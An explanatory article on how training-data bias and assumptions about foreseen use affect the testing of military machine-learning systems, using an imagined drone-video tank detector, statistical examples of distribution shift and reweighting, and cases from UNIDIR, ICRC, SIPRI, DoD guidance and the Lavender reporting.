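# Training-data bias and assumptions about use in the testing of military machine-learning systems

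## What is the problem, and how are learning weapon systems built and tested?

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to example data rather than from rules written by hand. Armed forces want such systems to pick out vehicles, people or patterns of activity in sensor data. The examples, called training data, come from particular places, cameras, seasons and opponents, all of which affect how the finished system behaves. Developers then measure the system on test data, which are examples they kept out of training but which usually come from the same places and cameras. A system can therefore do well in tests and badly in a war, and research on training-data bias in military systems is largely about this gap.

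One imagined system makes it easier to follow: a detector that finds armoured vehicles in drone video.

### One detector, from the test range to the front

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides the building of a learning system into specification, data preparation, training and assessment. In specification, the team decides on the system's inputs, its outputs and how to measure success. Here the inputs are video frames, and the outputs are boxes marked "armoured vehicle", each with a score. This specification already assumes that the drone will carry a daylight camera of roughly a certain resolution and look down from roughly a certain height.

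Next the team needs footage, and the cheapest place to get it is a training range. The team flies for three weeks in June over dry grassland, filming its own army's tanks and troop carriers, plus two foreign vehicles on loan. The crews park in the open because they are not under fire. The footage therefore contains no snow, almost no camouflage netting, and very few examples of enemy vehicles. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats this kind of mismatch as normal. Weapon developers mostly work far from the theatre of operations and may have no access to matching people or terrain. Even a difference in soil composition could degrade a system's perception.

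Annotators then draw a box around every armoured vehicle they can see, following instructions that define what counts. A tank counts, a wreck does not, and an armoured ambulance might. Annotators miss well-hidden tanks, so these are treated as empty ground in the data, which slightly trains the detector to ignore them. The label also does not record whose vehicle it is, so a commander who reads "armoured vehicle" as "enemy armoured vehicle" is making an assumption.

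Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers (a vision system may have hundreds of millions) until its boxes agree with the annotators' boxes. The objective function, a single numerical measure of how good the outputs are, determines what counts as agreement. If it penalizes a missed tank as much as a tractor mistaken for one, the team has taken a position on how those two errors compare in combat, whether or not anybody discussed it. The Department of Defense wants testers to check this choice against the real trade-offs of the mission, since the objective function is "the only guidance the learning algorithm has".

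Before training, the team set part of the footage aside as test data. The same guidebook gives ten to thirty per cent as typical and tells teams to verify that the portions are statistically similar. That is sound advice for checking whether the detector has merely memorised its examples, but it also guarantees that the test footage shows June grassland. The department warns that too much similarity can make an evaluation inapplicable to conditions that the system never trained on but will meet, while too little can make the system fail without teaching the testers much. There is no settled way to compute the right amount, and measures of similarity between datasets are still a research topic. To judge how well the data match the expected operating environment, the department says that teams will probably have to rely on expert judgement until they have results from later tests.

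Engineers run developmental testing while the design can still change, first on the trained detector and then on the system around it. Integration will probably move from a purely digital simulation to simulation with real hardware attached, then to a prototype, and then to a pre-production drone. Each step towards realism takes more manual work and time, so a team may run thousands of simulated passes over a village and a few dozen real ones. The simulated village reflects its builder's assumptions about what villages look like.

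In operational testing, typical users work with the complete system under conditions meant to resemble real use. Here the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds an independent test dataset that the developers never see. The dataset must represent operations and include some examples unlike the training data, which makes it a better test than a slice of the June footage. But somebody still has to choose the examples, and the manual directs testers to existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, so the test features the enemy that planners expected. In a live trial, the armoured vehicles will probably belong to the home army too, with soldiers playing the opponent on familiar ground under peacetime safety rules.

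The detector is then used in combat in February, when snow covers the fields. The army has switched to a cheaper drone with a different camera, and the opposing crews have hung nets and metal screens over everything. The foreseen use consists of the places, targets, sensors, opponents and tasks that the developers had in mind, whether stated or not. Field conditions are those the detector actually encounters. The Department of Defense expects the two to differ more over time, through new missions, the adversary's reactions or general change in the world, and asks programmes to keep measuring after fielding.

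### The assumption underneath

Ordinary evaluation rests on one premise: test cases and field cases come from the same mix. In symbols, let P be the mix of cases in the test data, where each case is an image x with its correct label y, and let ℓ be the cost of an error by the detector f. The team computes the average cost over n test cases,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and if the cases are independent draws from P, this average settles, as n grows, on the expected cost under P. A commander cares about the expected cost under Q, the mix in the field. If Q equals P, the test has estimated the right quantity. If it does not, the test has estimated something else, perhaps very precisely. The name for a difference between the two mixes is distribution shift. More June footage makes the estimate for P sharper and leaves the distance between P and Q where it was.

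*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work with it, defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". The assurance therefore has limits, and someone has to know what they are. The paper also acknowledges that a proper test can require more data than anyone could feasibly collect. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that the data an autonomous system gathers in the field must match the data used to develop and test it, but conflict is harsh and changeable, and adversaries try to prevent that match. He concludes that performance in use will not always equal performance in tests, and that some failures are certain, though no one can predict which.

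Exhaustive testing, which would remove the difficulty, is not possible. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that draws on a meeting with technical experts, notes that testers cannot try every input or even work out what percentage of the possible outputs they have seen.

### What the scores mean

Suppose the team's test data contain 1,000 frames. Of these, 200 show one armoured vehicle each, and the other 800 show fields, roads, lorries and tractors. The detector correctly flags 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800.

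- The *detection rate* is the share of real vehicles that the detector flags: 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. Engineers also call it recall or probability of detection.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of vehicle-free frames that it flags anyway: 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right. The detector raised 220 flags and 180 were correct, which gives about 82 per cent.

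The detector's accuracy, the share of all frames it got right, is 94 per cent. This is the least useful of the figures, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 80 per cent on the same frames. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but worthless.

*Confidence* is the score, from 0 to 1, that the detector gives each box. The team picks a threshold, and the detector reports only the boxes that score above it. With a threshold of 0.5, it might report a half-hidden tank at 0.55 and also a combine harvester at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, it would report neither. Lowering the threshold finds more tanks but raises more false alarms. Engineers plot this trade-off as an ROC curve, which shows the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The team normally chooses the threshold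 using test footage, so the detector goes into combat with a threshold that suited the test range.

A confidence score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if the detector's scores match actual frequencies. This agreement is called *calibration*. The ICRC raises the same issue when it asks what it would mean for a car's vision system to report "89% stop sign". If about 80 of every 100 boxes scored at about 0.8 contain armoured vehicles, the detector is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and an officer who takes the score at face value will be wrong twice as often as he expects.

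All these checks need cases with known answers, and their results hold for the mix those cases came from. If 200 vehicles are treated as independent draws, a measured detection rate of 90 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about four points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which June frames were selected for the test, but not for any effect of snow on detection.

The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability is how often a system fails. Predictability is knowing what it will do in a particular circumstance, and it depends on the environment as well as the design. A detection rate of 90 per cent measures reliability over many frames, but the platoon commander at the edge of a snowy wood needs to know what the system will do there.

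### Two routes from an error to harm

The consequences of a wrong box depend on what the army has connected the detector to. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, anything in its surroundings that fits a general target profile triggers it, so the user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Autonomous weapons need not use machine learning, and people have described landmines as a rudimentary example. A decision-support system provides information or recommendations and leaves any action to people.

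If the detector is installed in a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, and the munition is circling in autonomous mode, an error can lead directly to an attack. If the detector scores a tractor at 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the munition dives without anyone approving the attack. A supervisor may be watching, but can stop the dive only with an understanding of the situation, enough time, and a working link or control. The ICRC points to air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before operators could switch the systems off.

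When the same detector marks images for an analyst, the box around the tractor does no damage unless she accepts it. She may zoom in, see the trailer and dismiss it. But if she has learned over several weeks that the boxes are nearly always right, she may pass it on. This over-trust is called automation bias, and it makes the human check weakest where the detector has been right most often. If the detector misses a tank, no box appears, so the analyst has no reason to look at that frame again and no chance to correct the error. In the munition, if the detector misses a tank, the munition keeps searching and may reach the tractor.

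For the munition, testers therefore have to measure the detector together with the weapon and any means of intervention. For the screen, they have to measure the detector and the analyst as a pair, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* accordingly has testers evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This trial also assumes that analysts will behave in use as they do under test. An analyst who suspects, on the second day of an exercise, that the evaluators have planted false alarms is probably warier than the same analyst in her fifth month at the front.

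### Bias without blame

UNIDIR uses "bias" neutrally to mean a "deviation from a standard", without the accusation the word carries in ordinary speech. It identifies five sources of bias, only one of which is the training data. The neutral sense is useful here because anyone using it has to specify the standard. A system has a statistical bias if its outputs depart from a statistical standard, such as how often something in fact occurs, and a moral bias if its judgements depart from accepted moral norms. A system can have either kind of bias without the other.

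In UNIDIR's main example, which is civilian, a bank's software predicts loan defaults accurately, partly from home addresses, which in many places correlate with race. The software may have no statistical bias and can still unjustly harm people from one group. If poorer applicants do worse in an entrance exam because they had fewer books and tutors, a college may add points to their scores, deliberately introducing a statistical bias to reduce a moral one. Unequal results alone don't prove moral bias either. A warehouse that needs people who can lift 40 kilograms may hire more men than women on a relevant and fair criterion.

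The detector can show the same split. If it misses 20 tanks in one week and reports 20 tractors as tanks, its total count is exactly right, so the count shows no bias as an estimate of enemy strength. But if all 20 tractors belong to farmers in one district, those farmers bear all the risk of the errors. An army might respond by raising the detector's threshold near villages. The detector would then undercount tanks there. The army would have chosen this statistical bias to protect civilians, and many people would think the system better for it.

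Most of the detector's possible errors have to be judged against what is actually on the ground in February. Its developers cannot make that comparison, so they measure how far the detector's output deviates from the labels in their test data. If the test data have the same gaps as the training data, the measured deviation can be small even when the real one is large. This raises the question of when a system's behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in the field.

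## How do biases and assumptions about use get into the data?

Most gaps in a dataset come from ordinary decisions about cost and access, such as filming in June because the range was available then. But some errors that people blame on data come from the software or from how people use it. Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that public debate lumped these causes together, and they distinguished five of them. UNIDIR applied the same five to weapons a year later.

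### Five sources of bias

*Training-data bias* is a systematic error caused by training examples that misrepresent even the foreseen use. The June footage shows this bias if the army always expected to fight in winter.

*Focus bias* concerns which information a system uses. A targeting tool might treat being male and of a certain age as evidence of being a fighter. Even if that correlation is real in the data, using it may breach a legal or moral standard. But if the developers remove the information, the predictions may become less accurate. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between two biases, each relative to a different standard.

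*Processing bias* comes from the way the algorithm transforms its data, and developers often introduce it on purpose. Danks and London give the example of a weapon with an added module that stops it firing at apparent enemy fighters near a UNESCO-protected site. The module deliberately skews the weapon's decisions away from what the data alone would suggest. Engineers also smooth out odd examples so that a system doesn't fit noise. This is usually wise with a small dataset, but if only three of the filmed tanks had camouflage netting, the smoothing may treat those three as noise too.

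*Transfer-context bias* arises when people use a system in a context that was not foreseen. UNIDIR gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous weapon that works well on open terrain but behaves very differently in a crowded city. It adds that armies have often used weapons in settings, or against targets, that the weapons were not designed for.

*Interpretation bias* is a mismatch between what an output means and what its user takes it to mean. In UNIDIR's example, a weapon fires on ships that cross a boundary, but its commander believes that it sorts ships into friends and enemies. The weapon's software works as designed when it fires on a friendly ship inside the boundary and ignores a hostile one waiting just outside.

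### Bad data or wrong use?

Danks and London concede that there is "a fine line" between training-data bias and transfer-context bias. They imagine a self-driving car intended for use throughout the United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. It learns local driving customs and performs badly elsewhere in the country, which is training-data bias. If someone ships it to the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps to the left, its failure there is transfer-context bias. But if the developers had intended the car for worldwide use, the same failure would count as training-data bias, even though the car and its data would be identical.

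As in the previous section, P is the test data, and usually the training data too, and Q is the field. Let F be the mix of cases in the foreseen use. Training-data bias comes from a difference between P and F, and transfer-context bias from a difference between F and Q. The detector's errors depend on P and Q, not on F, but F affects who should act. The developers need better data if P misses part of F, but if Q lies outside F, a commander has used the system in conditions where nobody had promised it would work.

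F is often not written down. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) describe a threat-perception tool that was trained on rural data and may be inaccurate in cities. They class this as transfer-context bias, a term they use more broadly than UNIDIR does. Their definition covers any mismatch between a model's training and its environment of use, including cases where developers "did not account for all intended uses". Danks and London would call those cases training-data bias.

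Nobody can tell whether the rural tool's failure in the city is a fault in the data or a misuse of the tool without knowing what its developers had agreed to build. Suppose the contract specifies a tool "for patrols in the northern province", and the province is nine-tenths farmland with one large city. The developers film farmland because patrols spend most of their time there, but the commander reads "the province" as including the city. Both readings are reasonable, and the contract doesn't settle the question.

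### Why armed forces have so little suitable data

An army can't film next year's battlefield in the way that a self-driving car company can film the streets where its cars will drive, in snow as well as in clear weather. The army's opponent also has good reason to hide new equipment. Pictures of a rival's newest tank may come from a parade or a satellite, and look little like a drone's view of the tank in a wood. UNIDIR doubts whether a battlefield even has a stable context that data could represent.

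Armed forces mainly lack good labelled data rather than data as such, according to *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), another UNIDIR primer. They fly drones to carry out missions, so the footage is a by-product. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence personnel in which only 13 per cent of active-duty respondents and 32 per cent of civilians thought their agency had systems to label data effectively. Of the active-duty respondents, 65 per cent thought troops spent more time looking for the right data than using it. The survey is six years old and records opinions rather than audit findings, but defence data strategies from Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada describe similar problems.

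Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Departments keep their data separate, and Deng notes that even allies do not easily share sensitive material. The Australian defence department has acknowledged that its data standards differ from those of its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A team may therefore train its system on images from three weeks in grassland while another agency holds the winter images the team needs.

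The data that armed forces hold over-represent the places and people they have already watched. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a dataset can accurately record where an army targeted militants in the past and still be skewed in this way. If intelligence officers watched one valley for ten years and the next valley for one, most of the recorded militants will come from the first. A system that learns from those records will direct more attention there, and the extra attention will produce more records.

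Improving coverage (the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the data contain) can also cause problems. Bruun and Bo warn on the ICRC's law and policy blog that matching data more closely to a local population requires more information about that population, which can mean more surveillance and less privacy.

### What the cameras saw

Even a seemingly minor factor such as viewing angle can introduce bias. A drone that flies high collects steep views from above, and Deng observes that these may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies lower and looks across. He describes a US Army Research Laboratory test of an image classifier on subjects such as people, buildings and tanks. The classifier did poorly when the camera was directly overhead and improved as the camera moved away and the view became more slanted. The researchers suggested that the classifier might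 have learned from pictures of these kinds of object taken on the ground rather than from above.

Viewing angle also combines with the other conditions. Suppose five types of vehicle matter, in four seasons, on four kinds of terrain, from three angles and through two cameras. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 combinations. A June shoot over grassland, with one camera and one angle, covers at most five of them, or about one per cent. Many of the missing combinations will cause no trouble, since a tank in May looks much like a tank in June, but the team can't tell from the June footage which ones will.

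Bias can come from the sensor or the conditions in which it collects data. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an account of Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, describes a robot whose camera data come from the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range and which then misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. An infrared camera might register several radiators standing together, and the system might report a group of people. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show how errors can arise without any change in the object itself.

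The data a system collects in use can also be faulty. Holland Michel argues that they must be complete, relevant and accurate, and must match the development data. Drawing partly on his work, Deng lists missing, unlabelled, inaccurate, contradictory and deliberately falsified data. Dust, smoke, vibration and worn sensors cause some of these faults. Others come from an opponent who jams signals, attacks sensors or plants false examples in the data (data poisoning).

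Deng recommends filtering out corrupted data before they distort a training set. This is plainly right for planted examples, but less clearly right for frames obscured by dust or smoke, because battlefields have both. If a team deletes every frame in which annotators can hardly see the tank, the remaining data will only show tanks that are easy to see.

### What nobody filmed

A detector learns what not to label "armoured vehicle" from examples of other things. In the imagined test of the previous section, these were fields, roads, lorries and tractors. If the footage contains no combine harvesters or excavators, training never penalises the detector for flagging them. Whether it flags them depends on how much they resemble tanks in the features it uses.

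Wrecks and decoys are harder because they resemble working tanks. A burnt-out tank can keep its outline, and after some months of fighting there may be more wrecks than tanks along a road. Annotators were told not to count wrecks as tanks, but that instruction has no effect on data from a range without wrecks. To train the detector on inflatable decoys, the team would have to obtain some, decide how to label them and guess which kinds the opponent will use.

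Popular Science reports on an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm as able to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. One clip can't establish the cause, which might be missing training examples or a threshold that was too low. But it shows how a claim about telling two types of vehicle apart can leave a buyer uninformed about how the algorithm handles everything else in the picture.

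People can be absent from the data too. Blanchard and Bruun warn that developers may treat the male body as the standard when a system estimates a weapon's effects on people, or treat Western buildings such as churches as the standard for all civilian objects. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that datasets often contain few examples of people surrendering, because surrender is uncommon. At a workshop for that report, experts considered a hypothetical loitering munition that would not attack if it detected arms raised above the head. Several objected that gestures of surrender vary between cultures, so the munition could attack someone who was surrendering with a gesture its developers had not recorded.

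### Labels that stand in for something else

An annotator can usually see a tank, but can't see hostility, membership of an armed group or the use of a building. For these, developers use a proxy, something observable that they expect to go along with what they want to know. In a civilian example from UNIDIR, software that was supposed to predict whether released prisoners would commit another crime was trained on records of who was arrested again. Police watch some groups more closely and so arrest more of their members, and the software's predictions reflected that difference. Its users then treated predictions of arrest as predictions of crime.

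Buildings pose the same problem in a military setting. Participants in the SIPRI workshop compared two targets for a loitering munition, a weapons store and a temporary command centre. For both, the munition relied on features such as shape, layout, architectural style and building materials. A weapons store is military by nature, so these features may help identify it. A command centre is military only while someone uses it as one, and the building can return to civilian use without looking any different. Developers may add the movement of people around the building as a clue, but a system trained on too narrow a set of examples may then mistake a religious gathering for military activity.

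SIPRI describes two ways such biases can lead to civilian harm. A system may mistake civilians for threats, or it may fail to detect them. The first error could arise if developers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although Bruun and Bo point out that migrant workers may use them heavily. Developers might also label groups of armed young men as enemy fighters, which would endanger men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. The risk is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, since the system must then rely mostly on behaviour to identify them. People with some disabilities may also be at risk, because a system trained without examples of their behaviour can classify shouting or a failure to respond to a command as hostile.

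On the second path, a system with no training images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them near a target. A planner who relies on it will then expect fewer civilian casualties than the attack will cause. Using phone activity to estimate civilian presence similarly undercounts people who have little access to phones or the internet. Phone records can therefore harm civilians on both paths, since a system may flag a labourer as a suspect for using a prepaid card and may also treat a village without phones as empty.

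These mechanisms are plausible, but SIPRI could not measure how often they occur, because it relied on the literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases. It also defines bias more narrowly than UNIDIR does, as unintended and systemic unfairness towards individuals or groups, because governments have complained about this kind of bias and it bears on SIPRI's legal argument. Military testers would have to count two kinds of failure that the report leaves out. A detector that fails in snow isn't biased under SIPRI's definition, and the report doesn't pursue the case of a weapon that recognises only male fighters, since missing female fighters poses no humanitarian risk.

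### Lavender and the meaning of "militant"

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants, shows how much can depend on a label. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans, with little human oversight. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers identified only by initials (+972 Magazine, 2024), said that officers treated the system's output as if it were a human decision. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the investigation also claimed that human reviews could be as short as 20 seconds and that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

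The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but disputed the account of their role. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the military said that the AI's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions about targets.

Even if the 10 per cent error rate is right, it is hard to interpret without knowing who counted as a militant. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so a clerk, a police officer or a rescue worker could be on its payroll without being a fighter. If the training examples labelled such people as militants, the system would learn to treat their habits as signs of militancy. A reviewer using the same definition would then score these marks as correct, and the true share of non-fighters among those marked would be higher than 10 per cent. A definition that covered only fighters would avoid this problem.

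The military's reply concerns what people do after the system has marked someone, so it doesn't settle the matter. An officer who checks a name in 20 seconds might catch a mistaken identity, but he is unlikely to notice that the category itself is too wide, especially if he uses the same category. To judge whether it is too wide, an outsider would need the labelling instructions and a sample of the training examples.

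### The assumed share of targets

Every dataset also contains an assumption about how common targets are. In the imagined test footage, one frame in five showed an armoured vehicle, because the team had gone to the range to film them. Suppose the training footage has 40 blurred shapes that could be either a tank or a tractor, and 30 of them are tanks. Training will push the detector's score for such shapes towards about 0.75, because that fits the examples best. Over farmland where only one blurred shape in 40 is a tank, the detector will still score each one at about 0.75, and most of the shapes it flags will not be tanks.

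UNIDIR notes that a weapon's classifier may have to rely on assumed base rates (how often each kind of object occurs) when it has too few training examples. Developers also change the base rates in the data deliberately. If tanks are rare in the data, a team can add copies or artificial variants to give them more weight in training. Deng describes this as useful when a cyber-defence system has to recognise rare malicious traffic, but warns that a deliberate bias can have unintended effects. A team that knows the real share of tanks can correct the detector's scores afterwards, but the share among vehicles on a road depends on the opponent's plans. UNIDIR observes that developers rarely know the full extent of any mismatch between training data and real conditions.

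### Data that go out of date

A dataset that is accurate when collected can be wrong a year later. SIPRI gives the example of a decision-support system that estimates civilian presence from pre-war data. War injures people and changes how they move around. The share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict. A system that relies on the peacetime figure could underestimate the size of this vulnerable group by almost half.

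This case is hard to classify as either bad data or wrong use. The developers described the population correctly, and the army uses the system in the place and for the task they foresaw. SIPRI classifies it as "bias in use" and labels it "data drift", but one could equally blame the developers for not considering casualties when they expected a war.

Fresh data help only if they are good. Deng reports that more material now comes in than staff and systems can manage, so the right data are often obsolete by the time an analyst gets them. Some systems continue to learn from their users' reactions, which keeps them current in one sense, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that such a system may take on the preferences of individual users. If one analyst habitually dismisses alerts from a certain district, the system may gradually stop raising them, even for that analyst's replacement.

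### Assumptions inside synthetic data

Synthetic data, which are images or records that a computer generates, are an obvious answer to the shortage. A program can place a tank in snow, at dusk, under netting, and label it automatically, because the program already has the tank's position. It can also supply scenes that cameras rarely catch. Deng's example is people standing on their roofs to escape a flood, whom a rescue drone ought to recognise. The content of synthetic data depends on how the team makes them, and Deng distinguishes three methods.

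With rules-based methods, a person writes down how the data should look. For the detector, a rule might specify that crews drape nets evenly over the whole vehicle, but real crews might cover the turret and leave the tracks visible. Deng warns that the generated data reflect the developer's biases, conscious or not, and that fixed rules become outdated as conditions change. He also cites a case where a model trained on synthetic air-quality data outperformed one trained on the original measurements. The original data had gaps because a sensor had failed, and the synthetic data may have filled them. Filling gaps in sensor data is much easier than simulating an unfamiliar army's winter camouflage.

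Agent-based models simulate many individuals who follow simple rules and respond to one another. They can produce patterns that nobody programmed, and Deng hopes they will help armed forces prepare for the unexpected. But people still choose the starting rules. If those rules make every simulated villager run from gunfire, the data will include no one who stays behind because she can't run.

Deep-learning generators work from existing examples. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes images while another classifies them as real or synthetic, and both improve until the second can no longer tell the difference. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced these networks, learn to remove noise from corrupted images and can then produce new ones. Neither method gives the team independent knowledge of the battlefield. A generator trained only on footage from June will mostly produce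 images of June conditions, perhaps very convincing ones. Deng warns that if the original images carry assumptions about sex or race, the synthetic ones may amplify them, even where nobody has recorded either trait, because uniforms and visible weapons can carry the same associations.

Synthetic images also differ from real ones in small ways that a learning system can exploit. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. If the program always draws tanks with slightly sharper edges than their surroundings, the detector may learn to look for sharp edges. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but has no dependable link to the target. It will not help the detector find a real tank in fog.

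Deng reports one reason for optimism from an interview with a specialist: people generally trust synthetic data less than real data, and may therefore check them more carefully. With rules-based data the check can be quite direct, since a former tank driver can read the rule about netting and object to it. The June footage also contains the assumption that there is hardly any netting, but no one wrote that down as a rule.

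## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in the field?

A test score is an average, and an average depends on what goes into it. Let c be a condition, such as open desert or snowy woodland, and let e(c) be the detector's error rate in that condition. Let p_test(c) be the share of test cases that come from c, and p_field(c) the share of field cases. Then

test error = Σ p_test(c) × e(c)

field error = Σ p_field(c) × e(c).

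Suppose the armoured-vehicle detector gets 4 per cent of frames wrong in open desert and 40 per cent wrong in snow or woodland. If desert makes up 90 per cent of the test frames, the test error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 per cent. If the army then fights where desert makes up only 30 per cent of the frames, the same detector's error is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 40 = 29.2 per cent, even though the team measured everything correctly.

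In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) makes the same calculation for a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its seller has promised a German customer 90 per cent accuracy. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives 90.7 per cent, so the second tester would wrongly reject the program. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must appear in proportion to how often they occur in use. His main example is a driverless train, whose operator can count the level crossings and look up the weather, but an army has no such records for a war that hasn't started.

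A change in the mix does not always increase error. The gap between field error and test error is Σ (p_field(c) − p_test(c)) × e(c), which here is 0.6 × (40 − 4) = 21.6 percentage points. If the detector did equally well everywhere, the gap would be zero however much the mix changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, reports harmless shifts of this sort in data on incomes and hospital readmissions. If the army fought only in desert, the detector's error would be lower in the field than in the test.

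The formula also makes the optimistic assumption that e(c) is the same in the test and in the war. "Snow" might mean a light dusting on an open field in the test but drifts that hide a tank's tracks and lower hull in the war. The team can divide its conditions more finely, but then it has fewer frames for each one.

### When targets are rare

The share of targets matters even if every tank and tractor looks as it did in the test. If a detector that flags 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else is shown 10,000 objects, a larger share of its alarms will be false when fewer of those objects are targets.

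Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects and flags 90 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of the other objects. If half the objects on the test range are targets, it flags 4,500 targets and 50 other objects, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is about 99 per cent. If one in a hundred is a target in the field, it flags 90 targets and 99 other objects, and its precision drops to about 48 per cent. An officer who learned on the test range to trust the flags would be wrong more often than right when trusting them in the field.

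The detector's overall accuracy rises at the same time, from 94.5 to 98.9 per cent, because it errs less often on non-targets than on targets, and non-targets now make up nearly all of its inputs. Its error rate is 1 per cent plus 9 per cent times the share of targets, so it falls in a straight line as targets become scarcer. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) plots the same kind of straight line for a simulated classifier. Precision falls along a curve, and most of the drop comes when targets are already scarce.

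An army can correct a system's score for a known change in the share of targets. It converts the score to odds, multiplies by the new odds of meeting a target and divides by the old ones. If one object in five was a target in the training data, the old odds were 1 to 4. A well-calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Where one object in a hundred is a target, the corrected odds are 4 × (1/99) ÷ (1/4), or about 0.16, which gives a score of about 0.14. The correction fails if the targets also look different from those in the training data.

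### What a clean record proves

Programme managers like to report a long run of trials without a failure. If a detector fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) uses the same binomial model, which assumes that every run has an equal chance of failure. The 1 per cent limit would not be justified by 300 passes over one parked tank in one afternoon, because those passes are not independent.

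Even with independent trials, the bound only holds for the mix of conditions that the team tested. If 20 per cent of field cases occur under a condition that no trial included, the failure rate in those cases could be as high as 100 per cent. With a bound of 1 per cent for the other cases, the bound for the field is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 per cent.

A tester who finds it too harsh to assume that the system always fails in an untested condition can start from a Bayesian prior instead. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), a condition with t tests adds 1/(2 + t) times its share of use to the estimated risk, so a condition with no tests adds half its share. For the detector, this gives 0.8/302 + 0.2/2, or about 10.3 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the one-half that the tester assumed before running any trial.

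*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen, much as a naturalist might estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. Developers can check the bound after each test and stop when it is low enough. The method accounts for this repeated checking, which with ordinary statistics would give them many chances to stop on a lucky streak.

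Li and colleagues also prove that the chance of an unseen kind of failure shrinks towards zero as testing continues, provided that the set of possible outputs is countable. This addresses the worry that a learning system can fail in endless ways, but the proof only covers repeated draws from the distribution under test. The method extends to a different mix of cases in deployment if the developers know that mix, but they would have to guess it for a detector meant for an unknown battlefield.

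### Reweighting the results

A team that learns the mix of field conditions after testing can reweight its existing results instead of repeating the tests. Each test frame from condition c gets a weight of p_field(c)/p_test(c), so frames from conditions that are more common in the field than in the test set count for more.

In an example test set of 1,000 frames, 900 show desert and 100 show snow or woodland. The detector gets 36 of the desert frames and 40 of the others wrong. Each frame's weight is its terrain's share in the field divided by its share in the test set, which is 0.3/0.9, or one third, for desert and 0.7/0.1, or 7, for snow or woodland. The weighted errors are 36/3 + 40 × 7 = 292 out of 1,000, which gives the field error of 29.2 per cent without another drone flight.

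But the estimate now depends mostly on 100 frames. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 200 here. The margin of error rises from under two percentage points to almost seven.

*Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) tests a method for choosing the weights when they are unknown. The method makes the weighted test inputs resemble a sample of inputs from the field, and that sample needs no labels. In one simulated shift, this reduced the average error of the estimate from 0.163 to 0.046. As the overlap between test and field data shrank, the effective sample size fell from 218 to 26. Capping the weights keeps the effective sample size higher but leaves more bias. Raising the cap from 5 to 100 reduced the bias from 0.153 to 0.047 and the effective sample size from 52 to 4.

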